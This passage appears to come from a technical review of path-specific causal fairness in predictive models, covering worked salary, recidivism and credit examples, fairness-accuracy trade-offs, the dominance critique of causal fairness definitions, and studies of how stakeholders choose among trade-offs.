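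A published diagram can still be wrong, but publishing it at least lets outsiders notice a missing link. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated loan applicants who faced direct discrimination, and found that switching gender along the forbidden paths changed the decision for 43% of them. When they left the direct link out of the diagram, the figure fell to 1.2%.

### Three imagined teams

Plečko and Bareinboim end each of their three analyses with an imagined team choosing a predictor. The table gives approximate values for the options in two of the datasets, calculated from the rounded losses and the average changes in the gap. Salary gaps are men's average minus women's, in logarithms. COMPAS gaps are non-white minus white, in percentage points.

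| Effects removed | Salary gap | Salary loss | COMPAS gap | COMPAS loss (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Direct | 0.09 | 0.00 | 8 | 0.00 |
| Indirect | 0.14 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Spurious | 0.35 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Direct, indirect | −0.06 | 0.07 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Direct, spurious | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Indirect, spurious | 0.20 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |

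The salary team is building a tool to set pay for new government employees and removes only the direct effect. These figures support that choice, because men's typical pay would be about 9% above women's instead of 34%, and the error would hardly change. Removing the indirect effect as well would add 0.07 to the error and leave a small gap in favour of women.

A critic would ask why marital and family status are still allowed to affect pay. The team has permitted them along with education and job information because all of them belong to the same group of mediators. The remaining gap of 0.09 also understates the mediators' effect, since they contribute 0.15 in favour of men and the confounders offset this by 0.06 in favour of women. The critic might also object that the loss measures distance from past pay, because a government may have good reasons to depart from it.

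The recidivism team removes the direct and spurious effects, which narrows the gap from about 7 points to 5 and lowers AUROC by about 0.03. Removing the spurious effect alone would have left a slightly smaller gap, because the direct effect favours non-white defendants. The reason to remove the direct effect is that a court should not score people by race, and neither axis of the plot measures whether a predictor does so. The unconstrained predictor has a smaller gap than the one with only the direct effect removed, and about the same accuracy, so the dominance rule would reject the latter. A team that considers direct use of race unacceptable should therefore exclude every option that keeps the direct effect before looking for dominated ones.

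It is harder for this team to explain why it restricts the use of age but not of criminal records. Plečko and Bareinboim's hypothetical court makes the opposite choice, which would leave a gap of about 3 points with an AUROC loss of 0.09. The two choices differ by about 0.06 in AUROC and two points in the gap, and neither is better on both measures, so the plot cannot settle the disagreement.

The credit team leaves its predictor unconstrained. Removing the indirect effect would close only about 1.5 points of the gap and lower AUROC by 0.05, and after talking to a regulatory consultant, the team concludes that the mediators are justifiable because they reflect customers' spending behaviour. That reason covers financial history, but the mediators also include marital status, education and employment. A critic would ask how much accuracy is lost by removing the effect through each mediator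 separately. If financial history provides most of the predictive power, as seems likely, removing the effect through marital status might barely lower AUROC.

The same critic could ask why sex remains an input. Neither its direct effect nor the loss from removing that effect is distinguishable from zero, so the bank gains nothing measurable by keeping it. The imagined discussion also included no customers.

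### Why the best ratio can be a poor choice

The fairness-utility ratio, which divides the change in the gap by the excess loss, does not show how much of the gap a path accounts for. Suppose one path contributes 0.01 to a salary gap of 0.30 and another contributes 0.20. Removing the first effect adds 0.0001 to the loss and removing the second adds 0.01, so the ratios are −100 and −20. But a designer who wants the gap below 0.15 has to remove the second effect, because removing the first only lowers the gap to 0.29.

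Estimation errors can also rank the wrong path first. The rounded COMPAS averages give the direct effect a ratio of about −0.67, larger in magnitude than the ratio for either of the other effects, even though removing the direct effect widens the gap. The ratio is negative only because the measured loss is also below zero, which is probably an accident of training.

If partial removal is allowed, the ratio can't guide the choice, because it is best when almost nothing is removed. In the linear example, removing the whole direct effect narrows the gap by 1 and raises the loss by 0.25, a ratio of −4. Removing a tenth of it raises the loss by 0.0025, a ratio of −40, and removing a hundredth gives −400. It makes more sense to set a limit on either the gap or the loss and then minimize the other.

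### Partial removal

With partial removal, the separate points on the plot become a curve. In the linear example, the cheapest way to narrow the gap without reversing either effect is to shrink the weight of X to zero first and only then the weight of W:

| Predictor | Group gap | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| X + W | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5X + W + 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| W + 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5W + 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
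| 1 | 0 | 2 |

Closing the first half of the gap reduces accuracy by 0.25, and closing the second half reduces it by a further 1.75. An employer who sees this curve might stop at a gap of 1, or go a little further, but would need a strong reason to close the last quarter, which alone reduces accuracy by 1.19.

Plečko and Bareinboim mention that a designer can find such intermediate settings by training predictors with a range of penalty weights, inspecting the loss and the remaining effects, and picking one. But the same weight can remove most of one effect and almost none of another. To halve an effect, the designer could instead set its target to half its original size and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

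Edström and colleagues give the two penalties in their method separate weights, so the adjusted network minimises

distance from the unconstrained predictions + λ₁ × sensitivity to forbidden inputs + λ₂ × change in sensitivity to permitted inputs

Raising λ₁ closes the forbidden path more tightly, and raising λ₂ holds the permitted variables closer to their original influence.

Sometimes a predictor cannot do both. Suppose a year of experience adds £1,000 to a man's pay and £600 to a woman's. To have no direct effect of sex, a predictor must give a year of experience the same value for everyone, but to preserve the influence of experience it must use both values. Edström and colleagues prove that, for a forbidden direct path, the two goals are compatible only if the permitted variable's effect on the average outcome doesn't depend on the protected attribute:

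∂²E[Y | inputs] / ∂w ∂x = 0

They call this a strong assumption. When it fails, the compromise depends on the weights. The employer in the example might then pay men £900 and women £700 for each year.

The simulations, which used 500 datasets for each noise level, agree with the theorem. When the inputs' contributions to the outcome were additive, raising both weights reduced the effect along the forbidden path and better preserved the effects along the permitted ones. When the inputs multiplied each other, raising the weights still reduced the forbidden effect but did not preserve the permitted ones any better.

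In the additive case, the predictor was more accurate with λ₂ set to zero, but only because it spread the influence of the protected attribute over the two correlated variables. Its coefficient on the attribute rose from −1 to 0, and the other two fell from 1 to about 0.5. In the multiplicative case, using both weights gave the lower error but left some direct effect. The two weights were equal whenever both were used, so the simulations don't show the effect of favouring one goal over the other.

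### Policies that everyone would reject

In the linear example, ignoring W and correcting it can both close the whole gap, but the excess loss is 2 when W is ignored and 1 when it is corrected. Anyone who cares only about the gap and accuracy should prefer the correction, although it treats two people with the same experience differently.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove a much more general result of this kind, about decisions instead of predictions. They consider a decision-maker with a limited number of places and a set of stakeholders who may disagree about how much to favour one group over another. The stakeholders must agree on whether accepting a given person is worthwhile at all and on how people within the same group rank. A policy is strongly dominated if there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder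 prefers.

Under these assumptions, every undominated policy sets one threshold per group and accepts the people above it. According to the theorem, policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two other causal definitions are strongly dominated for almost every distribution of the data. "Almost every" means roughly that the exceptions have probability zero. The theorem also requires the stakeholders' valuations of people to be spread continuously, without large clusters at a single value.

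With two groups there are two admission thresholds, but the number of places is fixed, so choosing one threshold determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds, one of the definitions, requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The choice of threshold can satisfy one of these conditions, but the other will then hold only by coincidence.

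Their example is a college with 100,000 hypothetical applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target group with fewer educational opportunities on average. The college sees only race and a test score. Each stakeholder values an admission at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ if the applicant is in the target group. Stakeholders can choose different values of λ, but none can be negative. The plotted policies use λ = 1/4, so being in the target group counts as much as a 25-percentage-point higher chance of graduating.

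Nilforoshan and colleagues then forbid any effect of race on admission that runs through educational opportunities to the test score, for every combination of race and score. Only a lottery satisfies this requirement. An applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of the other group, so a policy that favours high scores lets race affect admission. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

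The lottery performs poorly under the equations in the appendix of *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. It admits about 16,700 applicants from the target group, and about 31,000 of the 50,000 admitted students graduate. Admitting the top-scoring half of each group would take the same number from the target group and produce roughly 38,000 graduates. Moving a few more places to the target group would then admit more of its applicants than the lottery does and still produce more graduates.

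### Replies to the dominance result

The lottery result depends on race affecting applicants' scores by different amounts. If race changed every score by the same constant, the college could satisfy the definition without a lottery by setting thresholds that differ by that constant. Correcting a mediator makes the same kind of adjustment in the linear example, where X raises everyone's W by exactly 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant effects to be rare.

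The part of the theorem about path-specific fairness also assumes that the requirement holds separately in at least two subgroups, so as stated it doesn't cover a constraint on the average effect over the whole population, which is the kind Plečko and Bareinboim use. The counting argument suggests that one average constraint may allow an undominated policy, but four at once, as in their definition, probably would not.

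*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018, since extended with these results) argues that the spirit of the critique also applies to approximate constraints. It distinguishes cases like admissions from those like diabetes screening, where there are enough tests for everybody and people largely agree on what a good policy is. It also notes that the US Supreme Court barred colleges in 2023 from explicitly considering race in admissions. That weakens the comparison in practice, since the policies that beat the lottery use a different threshold for each race.

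A more basic reply is that the set of stakeholders leaves out people who value the procedure itself. Someone who thinks that a person's race should never count against them might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to keep to that principle. The theorem doesn't prove them wrong, but it does show what we lose by following the principle, and it should alarm a designer who imposes a path constraint only to help a disadvantaged group.

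Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and write the preference for diversity directly into the objective. This requires choosing the bonus λ, which they call arbitrary. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) proposes setting λ so that, once the test score is known, also knowing the protected attribute would not improve the decision. In one simulated admissions round, this rule produced 97 fewer graduates in total and 394 more from the minority group. The rule replaces the value judgement about λ with one about which feature ought to matter, in this case the test score.

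*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) still uses a causal measure but applies it to the consequences of the policy. This measure compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. In the same admissions example, many undominated policies score perfectly on it, so the college can still choose among them.

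### Prediction loss and the value of decisions

The dominance result is about who gets a place, while excess loss is about how far predictions are from outcomes, so a change that adds more excess loss can have less effect on decisions. Suppose a lender earns £100 on a loan that is repaid and loses £400 on a default. It should lend when the chance of repayment is at least 400/500, or 80%. Changing an applicant's prediction from 50% to 60% doesn't affect the decision, but changing it from 79% to 81% turns a refusal into a loan. If the original predictions were right, the first change adds 0.01 to the applicant's expected squared error and the second adds only 0.0004.

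*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) used German credit records to find the lending policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity. It then scored the same policies by the lender's expected profit and by the benefit to applicants in each group. On these measures, many of the policies were no longer on the Pareto front.

The lender's profit also depended on the fairness standard. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit when a policy was judged by how well the worse-off group did, but kept less than 75% when both groups had to benefit equally. Neither standard separates causal paths, but the result is still relevant to step 1 of the procedure. If the predictor feeds a decision, the horizontal axis of the plot should show what the decision-maker loses, in money or missed cases, alongside the statistical loss.

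Gupta and colleagues want stakeholders to see the whole front before they commit to a fairness requirement. This conflicts a little with the advice to label paths before seeing any losses. One way to reconcile the two is to settle the diagram and the outright prohibitions first, then show stakeholders the plot when they choose the tolerances.

### Studies with real stakeholders

Several methods assume that people can read a trade-off and choose a point on it. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) asks policy makers to compare accuracy and two fairness measures in pairs, then converts the answers into weights that determine the decision thresholds. The paper leaves user studies to future work and expects that users will struggle to understand the fairness measures. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) plots a Pareto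 front for a bank and suggests which points the bank's stakeholders might prefer. It acknowledges that it has no principled way to pick one, and presents the plot as a way to get people to discuss what they would sacrifice.

According to *EARN Fairness* (2024), researchers commonly let stakeholders choose between models and infer their idea of fairness from the choice. This is easy for participants, but they don't see the measures behind the models, so their choice may not reflect what they believe. Step 7 would usually involve stakeholders negotiating an agreement on a fairness measure, and the paper found no earlier work that explicitly studied how they do this.

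*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) comes closest to a path-specific display. It presents a tool that shows a causal network and lets the user delete a link or weaken it by a chosen percentage. The tool then simulates a new dataset and reports accuracy alongside several fairness measures. In a demonstration on 3,000 Adult census records, the share of men with a high income was 19 percentage points above the share of women. Deleting three links from gender cut the gap to 6 points. Deleting one of them and weakening the other two by 25% and 75% cut it to 9.

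A model trained on Ghai and Mueller's fully altered version of the Adult data was 75% accurate, compared with 82% when they only dropped gender. They call the loss of accuracy slight, but 75% is about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Their tool reports one accuracy figure for all the changes together, so a user who wants to know how much accuracy is lost by removing each link has to delete the links one by one, and the answers will depend on the order of deletion.

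They also ran a user study, and Ghai's thesis, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), describes its design. Participants used D-BIAS and a similar tool that lacked the causal network. The second tool gave the same results as D-BIAS does when a user deletes every unfair link, so better results could not explain a preference for D-BIAS. Participants rated D-BIAS higher on trust, interpretability and accountability. These ratings are encouraging for steps 2 and 3, where people must understand a diagram and judge its links, but the study did not measure how much accuracy participants would give up to close a path. No published study seems to have shown stakeholders the excess loss for each path and recorded which setting they chose.
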